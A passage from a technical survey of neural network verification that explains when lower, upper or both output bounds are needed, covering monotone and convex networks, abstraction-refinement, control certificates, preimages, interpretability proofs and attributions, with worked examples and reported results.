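- `decision_thresh` sets a threshold for slope optimisation, so that the library keeps optimising only the cases whose bounds have not yet passed it.

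The first argument can loosen the output bound, as the comparison of the hybrid with GPUPoly showed. Reusing old hidden bounds on a smaller input set is sound but can also loosen the result, because fresh bounds might be tighter. Reusing them on a larger set would be unsound.

CTRAIN, a certified training library that calls auto_LiRPA, computes only lower bounds by default. In the source code shown in CTRAIN's *crown*, the functions for the full backward method and the hybrid both set `bound_upper=False` and build the margins from the correct labels. Ordinary certified training needs only lower bounds on these margins.

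Loss fusion needs the upper bound, so a user who turns on `loss_fusion` in CTRAIN's hybrid function must also set `bound_upper=True`. The call then computes both bounds, because auto_LiRPA computes the lower bound by default and the function has no option to turn it off. In the cost model, this takes four evaluations instead of three. Calling auto_LiRPA directly with `bound_lower=False` avoids the extra evaluation.

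## Monotone and convex networks, and abstractions that only raise the output

In an ordinary network, most hidden neurons need both a lower and an upper bound because raising a neuron's value can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. One bound is enough if raising the neuron's value is known to move the output in the same direction along every path. One can ensure this by building a monotone or convex network, or by copying the neurons of an ordinary network until raising each copy's value can only raise or only lower the output.

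### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. Non-negative weights and increasing activation functions guarantee this. (If the output is meant to fall as some input rises, one can negate that input first.) On a box, a monotone network has its minimum at the corner where every input is at its lowest value. Running the network there gives an exact lower bound, and running it at the opposite corner gives an exact upper bound. Each bound takes one evaluation and requires no bounds on the hidden layers.

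Few tasks are monotone in every input, but the difference of two monotone networks is far more flexible. Suppose f = g − h, where g and h are both monotone, and the inputs lie between the corners l and u. Then

- f(x) ≥ g(l) − h(u)
- f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l)

Computing one bound takes one evaluation each of g and h, and computing both bounds takes two of each, so dropping the upper bound halves the computation. The bounds are usually not exact because g and h are evaluated at different corners of the input box, which gives the same input two values at once, as in interval propagation.

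Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 2, where the exact range is 0 to 1. They write f as a difference in two ways:

| g | h | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| min(x, 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

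In the first row, g and h both rise between 1 and 2, and part of the rise cancels in f but not in the bounds. In the second row, only one of them rises at a time, so cancellation doesn't loosen the bounds.

### The total-variation limit

The second decomposition is the best possible. Take a chain of inputs in which no coordinate ever decreases, and add up the absolute changes in f along it. The total variation V is the largest such sum over all chains. Between neighbouring inputs, f changes by at most the rise in g plus the rise in h. Since neither g nor h can fall, the rises along the chain add up to at most the total rise in g and h from l to u, which is the distance between the two bounds. That distance is therefore at least V. Fingerhut and colleagues also prove that some decomposition attains V. In the example, f rises by 1 and falls by 1, so V = 2.

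The limit applies to each side separately as well. Adding the two bounds gives g(l) − h(l) + g(u) − h(u), which is f(l) + f(u) for every decomposition. The lower bound can therefore never exceed

(f(l) + f(u) − V)/2.

For the example this is −1. No decomposition can prove that f stays above −0.5 on the whole interval, although it does. Splitting the interval at 1 makes the proof possible, because the second decomposition gives the exact range of 0 to 1 on both halves.

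Any ReLU network can be written as a difference of monotone functions, since one can add a steep increasing function and subtract it again. The resulting bounds may be very poor. In the running network, let a = ReLU(p1) and M = max(4x2, 3x1), so that ReLU(p2) = M − 3x1. One decomposition of the output is

- g = min(8a + M + 12x1, 5M)
- h = 15x1 + 6a

At the corner (−2, −1), g is −28 and h is −30, and at (2, 3), g is 60 and h is 72. These values give bounds of −100 and 90, much looser than the −56 and 32 from interval propagation. A better decomposition would tighten the bounds, but the upper bound would still be at least 23, while the exact maximum is about 18.86. This limit holds because the output goes from 2 to −18 to −33 to −12 along the chain (−2, −1), (2, −1), (2, 1.5), (2, 3), so V is at least 56.

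*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies the same idea to trained networks. If the slope of f never falls below −s, then f(x) + sx is increasing, and f(l) − s(u − l) is a lower bound on f over [l, u]. With several inputs, the method picks a corner of the input box according to the likely sign of each slope, and subtracts an error term only for inputs whose slope may have either sign. It bounds the slopes by interval arithmetic, which requires both lower and upper bounds on the hidden neurons. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the output bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's for 70% of 250 images, but with six hidden layers this fell to 16%. The method was also slower than CROWN, taking 15 seconds per image on the smaller network compared with 0.78.

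### Training the decomposition

Fingerhut and colleagues train g and h directly instead of searching for a good decomposition. Both parts use the absolute values of their weights, so they stay monotone throughout training. ReLU alone would make each part convex, so a third of the hidden neurons use ReLU(z), a third use −ReLU(−z), which is concave, and the rest use tanh. The training loss is the squared prediction error plus β times the distance between the two bounds on a small box around an input. Computing the loss requires three evaluations of the network, one for the prediction and two for the bounds.

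The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly on small regression tasks (a curve with one input, a pendulum and a pair of connected water tanks). The average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, differed from that of unconstrained networks by at most 0.011.

The next table compares methods on the curve sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x, for inputs within 0.05 of a given point. All of them bound the same differences of monotone networks, trained with β = 0. Tightness is the distance between the bounds divided by the range found by sampling, so 1 is ideal. Larger numbers are worse, unlike with the ratio used earlier for interval training. Times are multiples of the time for the two-corner method.

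| Layers | Two corners | CROWN | α-CROWN | Time, CROWN | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 23.5 | 1,490 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 54.4 | 6,130 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 112 | 8,750 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 256 | 20,600 |

With eight layers, the two-corner method took 0.21 milliseconds, CROWN 54 milliseconds and α-CROWN 4.3 seconds. The two-corner bounds were 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's but tighter than CROWN's. With two or three layers, CROWN's bounds were clearly tighter than the two-corner bounds.

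The test is fairly easy for this architecture. The curve has six turning points between −3 and 3, so only about one in ten intervals of width 0.1 contains one. The curve is monotone on the other intervals, where a good decomposition can be exact.

Interval propagation gives exactly the same bounds on these networks, because with non-negative weights it evaluates each part at the two corners. It took about 11 times as long in auto_LiRPA, but it needs roughly the same number of operations, so much of the difference is probably software overhead. The training is the more important contribution. With three layers, raising β from 0 to 0.05 reduced the distance between the bounds from 1.82 to 1.004 times the sampled range, and R² rose from 0.985 to 0.988. A large β flattens the function itself, and with β = 1, R² fell to 0.939 on the curve and 0.865 on the tanks.

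Fingerhut and colleagues also report a large advantage over zonotopes with many inputs. With 20 inputs, the ratio was 1.07 for their method and 1.77 for zonotopes on an unconstrained network. With 100 inputs, the ratios were 1.17 and 360, but that unconstrained network had failed the paper's accuracy threshold for fair comparisons. They report no results for classification.

### Convex networks: an easy minimum and a hard maximum

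Input-convex networks are the convex ReLU networks mentioned earlier, with non-negative weights after the first layer. They may also connect the inputs directly to later layers, using weights of any sign.

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so evaluating a convex network and its gradient at one point gives a linear lower bound valid for all inputs. The backward pass produces this tangent plane when α = 1 for the neurons active at that point and α = 0 for the others. No coefficient is negative, so hidden-layer bounds are not required.

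Both lower bounds found earlier for q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2) come from such planes. The plane x1 + 6x2 touches q2 at the centre (0, 1). The flat plane at height 0 touches it at (0, 0), where both ReLUs have input 0, and gives the exact minimum. The right slopes always give the exact minimum of a convex ReLU network over a box, so the convex relaxation barrier does not affect the lower bound.

The maximum lies at a corner of the box. For q2, the four corners give 2, 6, 18 and 20, so the maximum is 20. Checking every corner is practical for five inputs, where the box has 32 corners, but impractical for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, where it has 2^784.

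No efficient method avoids this in general unless P = NP. Take any set of points with connections between some of them, give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network compute the sum of

|xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)

over all connected pairs. This is a convex network with one hidden layer. At a corner, every input is 0 or 1, which divides the points into two groups, and the output counts the connections between the groups. Finding the maximum therefore solves the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The minimum is 0, wherever all the inputs are equal.

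### Certifying one class

This imbalance suits tasks in which attackers want to cause only one kind of error. In spam filtering, for example, they want the filter to accept spam but have no reason to disguise an honest email as spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) builds classifiers for such tasks. A simple feature map φ transforms the input x, and a convex network g computes a single score from the result. The classifier assigns the sensitive class, such as spam or malware, if g(φ(x)) is positive.

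Let K be a Lipschitz constant of φ, meaning that changing x by a distance d changes φ(x) by at most Kd. By the tangent plane at φ(x), a change δ in the input can lower the score by at most K‖δ‖ times the size of the gradient. The score thus stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ₚ < g(φ(x)) / (K‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, with no binary search over ε.

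For example, suppose a classifier without a feature map assigns the sensitive class when q2 exceeds 4. At (0, 1), q2 is 6, so the score is 2, and the gradient is (1, 6). If each input may change by up to ε, the certified radius is 2/(1 + 6) = 2/7. If ε limits the sum of the sizes of the two changes, the radius is 2/6 = 1/3. Both radii are exact because no ReLU switches before the score reaches zero.

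Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on pairs of similar classes, where it took 1.6 to 3 milliseconds per input. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius, even on a smaller network. Randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of the input and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability, took about 2 seconds on digits and 112 seconds on malware files.

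The radii matched or exceeded those of every other method for limits on the sum of all changes. For these limits, the formula divides by the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as images get larger, whereas for the usual box it divides by the sum of the entries, which tends to grow. The box radii were comparable to those of α,β-CROWN and smoothing, but a specialised architecture did much better on images of digits and clothing.

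On the malware data, a radius of r means that changing any r bytes of a file cannot hide it. This guarantee is limited because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes at once. The experiment distinguished one family of malware from others, rather than malware from harmless programs, because licensing prevents the distribution of harmless programs.

### What the other class pays

The other class gets no certificate, because proving that an input stays in that class requires an upper bound on g, which the tangent plane does not provide.

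It may also lose accuracy. Adding a constant to the score enlarges every radius for the sensitive class but also makes the classifier assign more ordinary inputs to that class. In the extreme, the classifier labels every input as malware, so the radii are infinite and every harmless file is misclassified. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore chose the constant that made accuracy equal on both classes before comparing methods.

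Convexity also restricts the classifier, because without a feature map the inputs assigned to the ordinary class must form a convex set. When Pfrommer and colleagues trained such a network to separate cats (the sensitive class) from dogs in CIFAR-10, it reached only 73.4% accuracy on the training images and 57.3% on the test images. With dogs as the sensitive class, it reached 77.2% and 63.9%. The feature map φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the data, improves accuracy but generally reduces the radii.

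Convexity itself does not force the poor training accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some input-convex network classifies the whole training set correctly, because no cat image in the set is a weighted average of the dog images. They leave open how to train such a network.

### Giving every neuron one direction

An ordinary network is neither monotone nor convex, but a verifier can still replace it with a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Any upper bound on the smaller network's output then holds for the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) introduced this method for proving that an output f never exceeds a constant c. Applying the method to −f proves a lower bound on f.

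The method first labels each hidden neuron "inc" if raising its value raises the output, or "dec" if raising its value lowers the output. In the running network, q2 is inc and q1 is dec. The paths from p1 to the output have opposite signs, so the method splits p1 into two copies with the same incoming weights. The inc copy feeds only q2 and the dec copy feeds only q1.

Elboher and colleagues also require all the outgoing weights of a neuron to have the same sign. Increasing ReLU(p2) raises the output along both paths, but its weights are −2 to q1 and 1 to q2, so p2 needs two copies as well. The running network grows from four hidden neurons to six and computes exactly the same output. In the worst case, each neuron needs four copies, one for every combination of sign and direction.

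### A merge worked by hand

The second step merges neurons of the same layer and type. For two inc neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original incoming weights, and each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original outgoing weights. A merged dec neuron takes the smaller incoming weight instead.

Taking the larger weight raises a neuron's value only if the incoming values are non-negative. This holds after a ReLU but may fail for the inputs. One can fix this by measuring each input from the bottom of its range. With y1 = x1 + 2 and y2 = x2 + 1, both between 0 and 4, the first layer of the running network becomes

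- p1 = 2y1 + y2 − 5
- p2 = −3y1 + 4y2 + 2

The inc copy of p1 and the copy of p2 that feeds q2 have the same type. Treating the constants like weights, the merged neuron is

m = ReLU(2y1 + 4y2 + 2).

It is never smaller than ReLU(p1) or ReLU(p2), so 3m is never smaller than q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2). The other two copies still compute q1 exactly. The new output is

3m − 2 ReLU(q1),

which is never below the original output.

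The largest value of the new output on the box is 498/7 (about 71.1), compared with 132/7 (about 18.9) for the original. The bound is this loose because the merged neurons have very different weights, with p1 rising as y1 rises and p2 falling. In a larger network, a verifier has many pairs to choose from and can merge neurons with similar weights first.

### Refinement

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 25. The merged network violates it at (x1, x2) = (6/7, 3), where its output is 71.1. The verifier runs the original network on the same input and gets 132/7, or about 18.9, so the counterexample is spurious. It refines the merged network by splitting a neuron off again, and tries the proof again. Here one refinement restores the original network, but in larger networks the verifier may finish while many neurons are still merged.

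To decide what to split, Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with its merged version on the spurious counterexample. They multiply the difference in the neuron's value by the difference in one of its incoming weights, and split off the neuron with the largest product. Each refinement lowers the abstract network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original network's. Since there are finitely many neurons to split off, the procedure is complete if the underlying verifier is.

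Merging can continue as far as possible, which leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or stop as soon as the merged network violates the property on some sample input. Full merging was almost always faster on ACAS Xu, even though it required more refinements.

### Measured gains

Elboher and colleagues added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier that builds on Reluplex, and gave each problem up to 20 hours. Marabou solved 58 of 90 ACAS Xu problems with the method and 35 without it. On the problems both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final networks were easier to verify even though they had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310.

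On local robustness, the method solved 805 of 900 problems, compared with 893 for Marabou alone, but its median time on the problems both solved was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for Marabou. The proof is almost immediate when a coarse network is enough; otherwise, the repeated refinements can take longer than verifying the original network.

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) improve the method by dropping the requirement that a neuron's outgoing weights have the same sign, so a network at most doubles in size. The network in the running example then needs five hidden neurons, because p2 is not split.

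They also add a step called Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. Freeze sets an inc neuron to its upper bound and a dec neuron to its lower bound, so it uses only one of each frozen neuron's hidden-layer bounds. In the running network, freezing the inc copy of p1 at 7 gives a largest output of 32, much better than the 71.1 from the merge.

Their tool, NARv, runs an existing verifier on the reduced networks. The table shows the number of problems solved with Marabou and the average time, with a limit of ten hours per problem:

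| Problems | Radius | Marabou alone | With NARv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 | 0.02 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) |
| MNIST, 25 | 0.03 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) |
| MNIST, 25 | 0.05 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 0.001 | 12 (8,824 s) | 12 (1,582 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 0.004 | 0 | 7 (15,201 s) |

NARv is slower than the earlier tool only on the easiest problems. On ACAS Xu with a radius of 0.01, NARv took 50 seconds on average, while the two versions of the earlier tool took 629 and 1,373 seconds. With a radius of 0.04 and a one-hour limit, NARv solved 886 of 900 problems and the earlier tool solved at most 327. The earlier tool's final networks had between 684 and 887 hidden neurons in these tests, compared with 300 in the originals, so it often failed to merge the copies it had created.

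*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes another variant, which reuses earlier results where the verifier would normally start over after each refinement. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which a merged inc neuron is active. After that neuron is split in two, the case in which both parts are active needs no new proof, provided the other case splits match. On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems, reusing such results reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5%. Tracking these results took nearly 10% of the running time, and the method required changes to the underlying verifier.

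All these gains are over Marabou and Planet, which are both solver-based verifiers. Liu and colleagues did not test their reductions with bound propagation, so it is unclear how much a smaller network with looser weights would help a verifier such as β-CROWN.

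## Control, preimages and explanations: which uses need one side and which need both

Using a monotone or convex network makes one bound sufficient, but which bounds are needed depends just as much on the question. Although proving that a controller is stable, finding the inputs that lead to a given output and explaining a prediction all use the same bounding methods, they differ in whether they need a lower bound, an upper bound or both.

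### Stability and safety certificates

A neural network controller reads the state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Let g(x) be the state one time step after state x. To prove that the system settles at a target state x*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is 0 at x* and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, the state must approach x*. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, this means

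(1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ 0.

The controller, the system's dynamics and V together form one large network with one output, so a lower bound on that output is enough.

The condition usually holds only near the target, in the region where V is below some level ρ. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so Li and colleagues take a box around this region and require that at every point in the box either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the condition holds and g(x) stays in the box. Checking that g(x) stays in the box requires both a lower and an upper bound on each of its coordinates, so even this certificate is not purely one-sided.

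The target causes another difficulty because the expression is exactly 0 there, so a bound that is at all loose falls below 0 on every box that contains x*. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. If they leave out the neighbourhood, the proof shows that the system reaches it, but not what it does inside.

A barrier function h certifies safety instead. It is non-negative on the safe states, and the system can never leave them if

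∇h(x) · v(x) + c·h(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where v(x) is the rate at which the state changes and c is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears 0. This is again a lower bound on one expression. The verifier handles the gradient ∇h by adding the operations that compute it to the network and bounding them like any others.

The lower bound can also guide training. Li and colleagues divide the region into small boxes, penalise every box whose lower bound is negative, and split the boxes where training fails to raise the bound. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

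A property that needs only a one-sided bound can still be hard to verify. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a specialised method that verified a Lyapunov function with 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved any of the conditions after two hours. A certificate also applies only to the model of the system. In a stability benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's dynamics replaces the equations, so a proof covers the approximation and not the quadrotor.

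### Preimages from inside and outside

A preimage is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, for example all x in a box with f(x) ≥ 0. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, but linear bounds enclose it from both sides. If L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) on the box, then

{L(x) ≥ 0} ⊆ {f(x) ≥ 0} ⊆ {U(x) ≥ 0}.

The lower bound gives an inner set, in which every input has the desired output. The upper bound gives an outer set, which contains every input with that output. Finding starting states that certainly reach a goal requires the inner set, while ruling out every state that might lead to a crash requires the outer set of the crash states.

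On the full input box of the running network, the linear bounds from the first backward passes are useless for this purpose. The lower one is negative everywhere and the upper one positive everywhere, so the inner set is empty and the outer set is the whole box. A smaller box works better. For x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [1, 3], p1, p2 and q2 are always positive, and only q1 = 14x1 − 4x2 is unstable, with bounds −5 and 10. The backward passes give

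- output ≥ (−53x1 + 34x2 − 20)/3, using the chord of q1
- output ≤ −27x1 + 14x2, using the lower line with α = 1

The inner set covers 62% of this box, and the true preimage covers 78%. The outer set is exact only because of the slope chosen. With α = 0, the upper bound would be x1 + 6x2, which is positive on the whole box, so the outer set would be the whole box.

For a target of the form f(x) ≤ h, the upper and lower bounds swap roles. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses this form and computes both sets at once for networks with polynomial activation functions. It accepts a region when the upper bound is below h, discards it when the lower bound exceeds h, and otherwise splits it. Albool and Shoukry also applied the method to a polynomial imitation of TinyBERT, a small language model, but the guarantees hold only for the imitation.

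### INVPROP: letting the output narrow the inputs

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) builds an outer set from lower bounds alone. For each chosen direction c, its method, INVPROP, computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs whose outputs lie in the target set. Each direction gives one flat boundary, and the outer set is the region inside all of them.

Take the inputs of the running network with output f(x) ≤ −40, and ask how small x1 can be. On this set f(x) + 40 is never positive, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

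x1 ≥ x1 + γ(f(x) + 40) ≥ x1 + γ(4.125 − 1.75x1 − 0.875x2).

The second step uses the linear lower bound on f. At γ = 4/7 the x1 terms cancel, leaving 33/14 − x2/2, which is at least 6/7. Clipping made the same cut during branch and bound, since the inputs it keeps are also an outer set. The output never falls below −33, so the true preimage is empty and the bound is still loose.

INVPROP tightens the outer set by applying the same constraint to the hidden neurons. It computes both a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so the saving at the input does not extend to the hidden layers. Unlike ordinary hidden bounds, which depend only on earlier layers, these bounds also depend on later layers, so the method has to go through the network several times. In one test, the repeated rounds shrank the outer set by four orders of magnitude.

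The table compares INVPROP with earlier methods. The double integrator is a simple model of a moving object, which the test traces back ten steps from an obstacle. The last test uses a classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar data, and the preimage contains the inputs that the network classifies as familiar.

| Test | Method | Volume of the outer set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | 4,021 times the true volume | 42.9 s |
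| Double integrator | INVPROP | 1.46 times | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor, six dimensions | ReBreach-LP, 15,625 parts | 0.064 | 662 s |
| Quadrotor, six dimensions | INVPROP | 0.0000249 | 214 s |
| Unfamiliar data | Mixed-integer solver | 1.47 times | 1,562 s |
| Unfamiliar data | INVPROP | 4.39 times | 3.8 s |
| Unfamiliar data | INVPROP, four parts | 1.14 times | 12.0 s |

Kotha and colleagues describe the quadrotor result as 257 times tighter, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570. In the last test, INVPROP with four parts outperforms the exact solver because a union of four convex sets can fit a non-convex preimage more closely than a single convex set.

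The same idea helps ordinary verification. A counterexample to "f is positive" must have f(x) ≤ 0, so the verifier can assume this while it bounds the hidden neurons. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proved images from 149 to 154. On an object detection network with 167,000 neurons, it proved six properties that had previously timed out. These gains are modest. If every layer uses the constraint, computation grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues applied it only to the last two hidden layers of the object detector.

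### Guarantees on average accuracy

Certified accuracy, as earlier sections used it, covers the images in a test set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove statements about a model's average score over a whole distribution of inputs:

E[score] ≥ b.

If the score is accuracy, each input proved to be classified correctly counts as 1 and every other input counts as 0. The proof therefore needs only lower bounds on margins. An undecided input lowers b but does not make b wrong.

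They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. Shorter proofs rely on an understanding of how the model works, which is that it attends most to the largest number and copies it. One of them, the cubic proof, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and derives the rest from these. The table gives averages over 151 models:

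| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a refined error bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the full check and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because they must assume that all the unexplained parts of the model combine in the worst possible way.

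Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, apply the approach to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. They build an idealised version of the network from their explanation of it, then use

real margin ≥ idealised margin − largest possible effect of the differences.

This takes a lower bound on the first term and an upper bound on the second, as the sign rule for neurons would require. The proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the bound is loose, and the bound's value alone is not enough to determine which.

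Checking every input stops being possible as inputs grow, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, so the approach depends on short proofs. Until recently people had to write these by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

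error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error,

where K limits how much the layer can amplify a difference. Only an upper bound on the error is needed, but it compounds. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bound is informative within a single layer of one type and vacuous for the whole model.

### Reachable sets over several steps

A reachable set contains every state that a system may be in after a given number of steps. The simplest method encloses it in a box, so it needs numbers with

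lower ≤ g(x) ≤ upper

for every coordinate of g(x). That box is then the input set for the next step. An input box has two ends in each dimension, so the method needs both bounds at every step except perhaps the last.

Suppose an object has position x1 and speed x2, both between −1 and 1, and a controller changes them to 0.8x1 + 0.5x2 and −0.4x1 at each step. After one step, the position is between −1.3 and 1.3 and the speed is between −0.4 and 0.4. The upper bound on the position after two steps is 0.8 · 1.3 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 1.24. The 0.4 in this sum is the upper bound on the speed after one step, which comes from the lower bound on the initial position.

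Carrying boxes forward also loses precision. Substituting the first step into the second gives a position of 0.44x1 + 0.4x2, which never exceeds 0.84. *Closing the Loop* keeps the relations between steps by joining all the steps into one graph and running bound propagation through it. The intermediate states behave like hidden layers, so they still need both bounds, but the property checked at the end may need only one.

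Proving that an object avoids something takes one bound. If an obstacle occupies positions 4.5 to 5, the upper bound of 1.24 proves that the object has not reached it, regardless of the lower bound or the speed. Proving that the object has arrived inside a target box takes both bounds on every coordinate. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which looks for sets of states that a system never leaves, uses α,β-CROWN to check directly whether a given set with flat faces contains every output. Each face is one inequality, so a box in six dimensions has twelve.

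### Feature attributions

Attribution methods assign each input feature a share of the network's output. SHAP, one of the most popular, averages the effect of adding a feature over all coalitions, which are the combinations of other features that might already be present. For the running network at (2, 1.5), with absent features set to 0, the output is 0 with neither feature, −24 with x1 alone, 9 with x2 alone and −33 with both. Adding x1 changes the output by −24 or −42, so its attribution is the average, −33. Adding x2 changes it by 9 or −9, so its attribution is 0.

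With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, too many to enumerate when n is large. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, group the coalitions, use bound propagation to bound the effect of adding the feature within each group, and add up the results:

Σ weight · lower bound ≤ attribution ≤ Σ weight · upper bound.

Each split divides a group of coalitions into those that include some other feature and those that don't. In the example, perfect bounds on a single group would place the attribution of x1 between −42 and −24. One split gives two groups of one coalition each, and the lower and upper bounds then both equal −33.

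The method needs both lower and upper bounds because the user wants an attribution's value, not just its sign. A lower bound on a feature's attribution would be enough to prove that it is positive. Even for that proof, the method would need both bounds on the network's output for almost every coalition, because it computes all the attributions together and a coalition's output counts positively for the features it contains and negatively for the others.

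Verified SHAP found the exact attributions for an MNIST image divided into 64 blocks in 34 seconds, despite the 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because the output was constant over large groups of them. On tabular data, plain enumeration was faster for up to 2²⁰ coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that, while Verified SHAP reached exact values for up to 2²⁵. With 60 features, it got within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach 1% in ten minutes. On three other data sets, it found no tight bounds.

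Another kind of explanation identifies a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers to certify that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a region of inputs. If agreement means that their scores differ by at most δ, the proof must bound the difference from above and below.

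### Mixed-integer encodings

An exact solver needs both bounds because u and l appear as fixed numbers in the mixed-integer constraints given earlier for cutting planes, which use an on-off variable δ for each unstable ReLU. If either bound is wrong, the encoding excludes real behaviour of the network. The encoding stays correct when a bound is valid but loose, though the solver usually takes longer.

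The sign rule still allows an exception in the last hidden layer. When the solver minimises the output of the running example network, it makes ReLU(q2) as small as possible because its weight is positive. Constraining the value to be at least 0 and at least q2 is then enough, with no on-off variable. ReLU(q1) needs the full encoding because its weight is negative, so the solver would increase it without limit under those two constraints alone. As with the chords, most neurons further back need both bounds.

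The following table compares the uses by what they need at the output, or at each step where there are several:

| Use | Bounds needed |
|---|---|
| Decrease of a Lyapunov function | Lower |
| Keeping the next state in a box | Both, for every coordinate |
| Barrier function | Lower |
| Inner set for f(x) ≥ 0 | Linear lower |
| Outer set for f(x) ≥ 0 | Linear upper |
| Average accuracy | Lower, on margins |
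| Avoiding an obstacle at the last step | One, on one coordinate |
| Boxes carried over several steps | Both, for every coordinate |
| Value of an attribution | Both |
| Mixed-integer encoding | Both, for most unstable hidden neurons |

### A lower bound is not an estimate of the worst case

A lower bound limits the worst value the network can produce but does not estimate it, though people often read it that way. The gap between the two depends on the method as much as on the network. One of the short proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, for models that are right 99.92% of the time.

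The same mistake makes comparisons between networks unreliable. On one MNIST network in the GPUPoly experiments, the hybrid method proved no images robust, while the full backward method proved most of them robust. If each method had been applied to a different network, the network checked with the full backward method would have looked far safer. Likewise, a controller trained on its own lower bounds may have a better bound than another controller whose true worst case is at least as good.

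The true minimum lies between the lower bound and the output at any actual input, so measuring how close the bound is requires finding an input with a low output. Li and colleagues use this to turn a verifier into an optimiser. They search each box for good inputs, discard every box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found, and continue until the computing budget runs out. A small remaining gap certifies that the best input found is close to optimal. On the running network, the bound of −36.75 and the input (2, 1.5), where the output is −33, confine the minimum to an interval of width 3.75. With only the centre of the box, where the output is 6, the same bound would give an interval of width 42.75.

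## How large a network can be verified, and how far the answers can be trusted

The best public evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. Verifiers now settle most of its problems, including some on networks with over 100 million parameters. For language models, though, the results cover only single layers or extremely small input sets. The competition also shows that verifiers sometimes give wrong answers.

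### The 2026 competition

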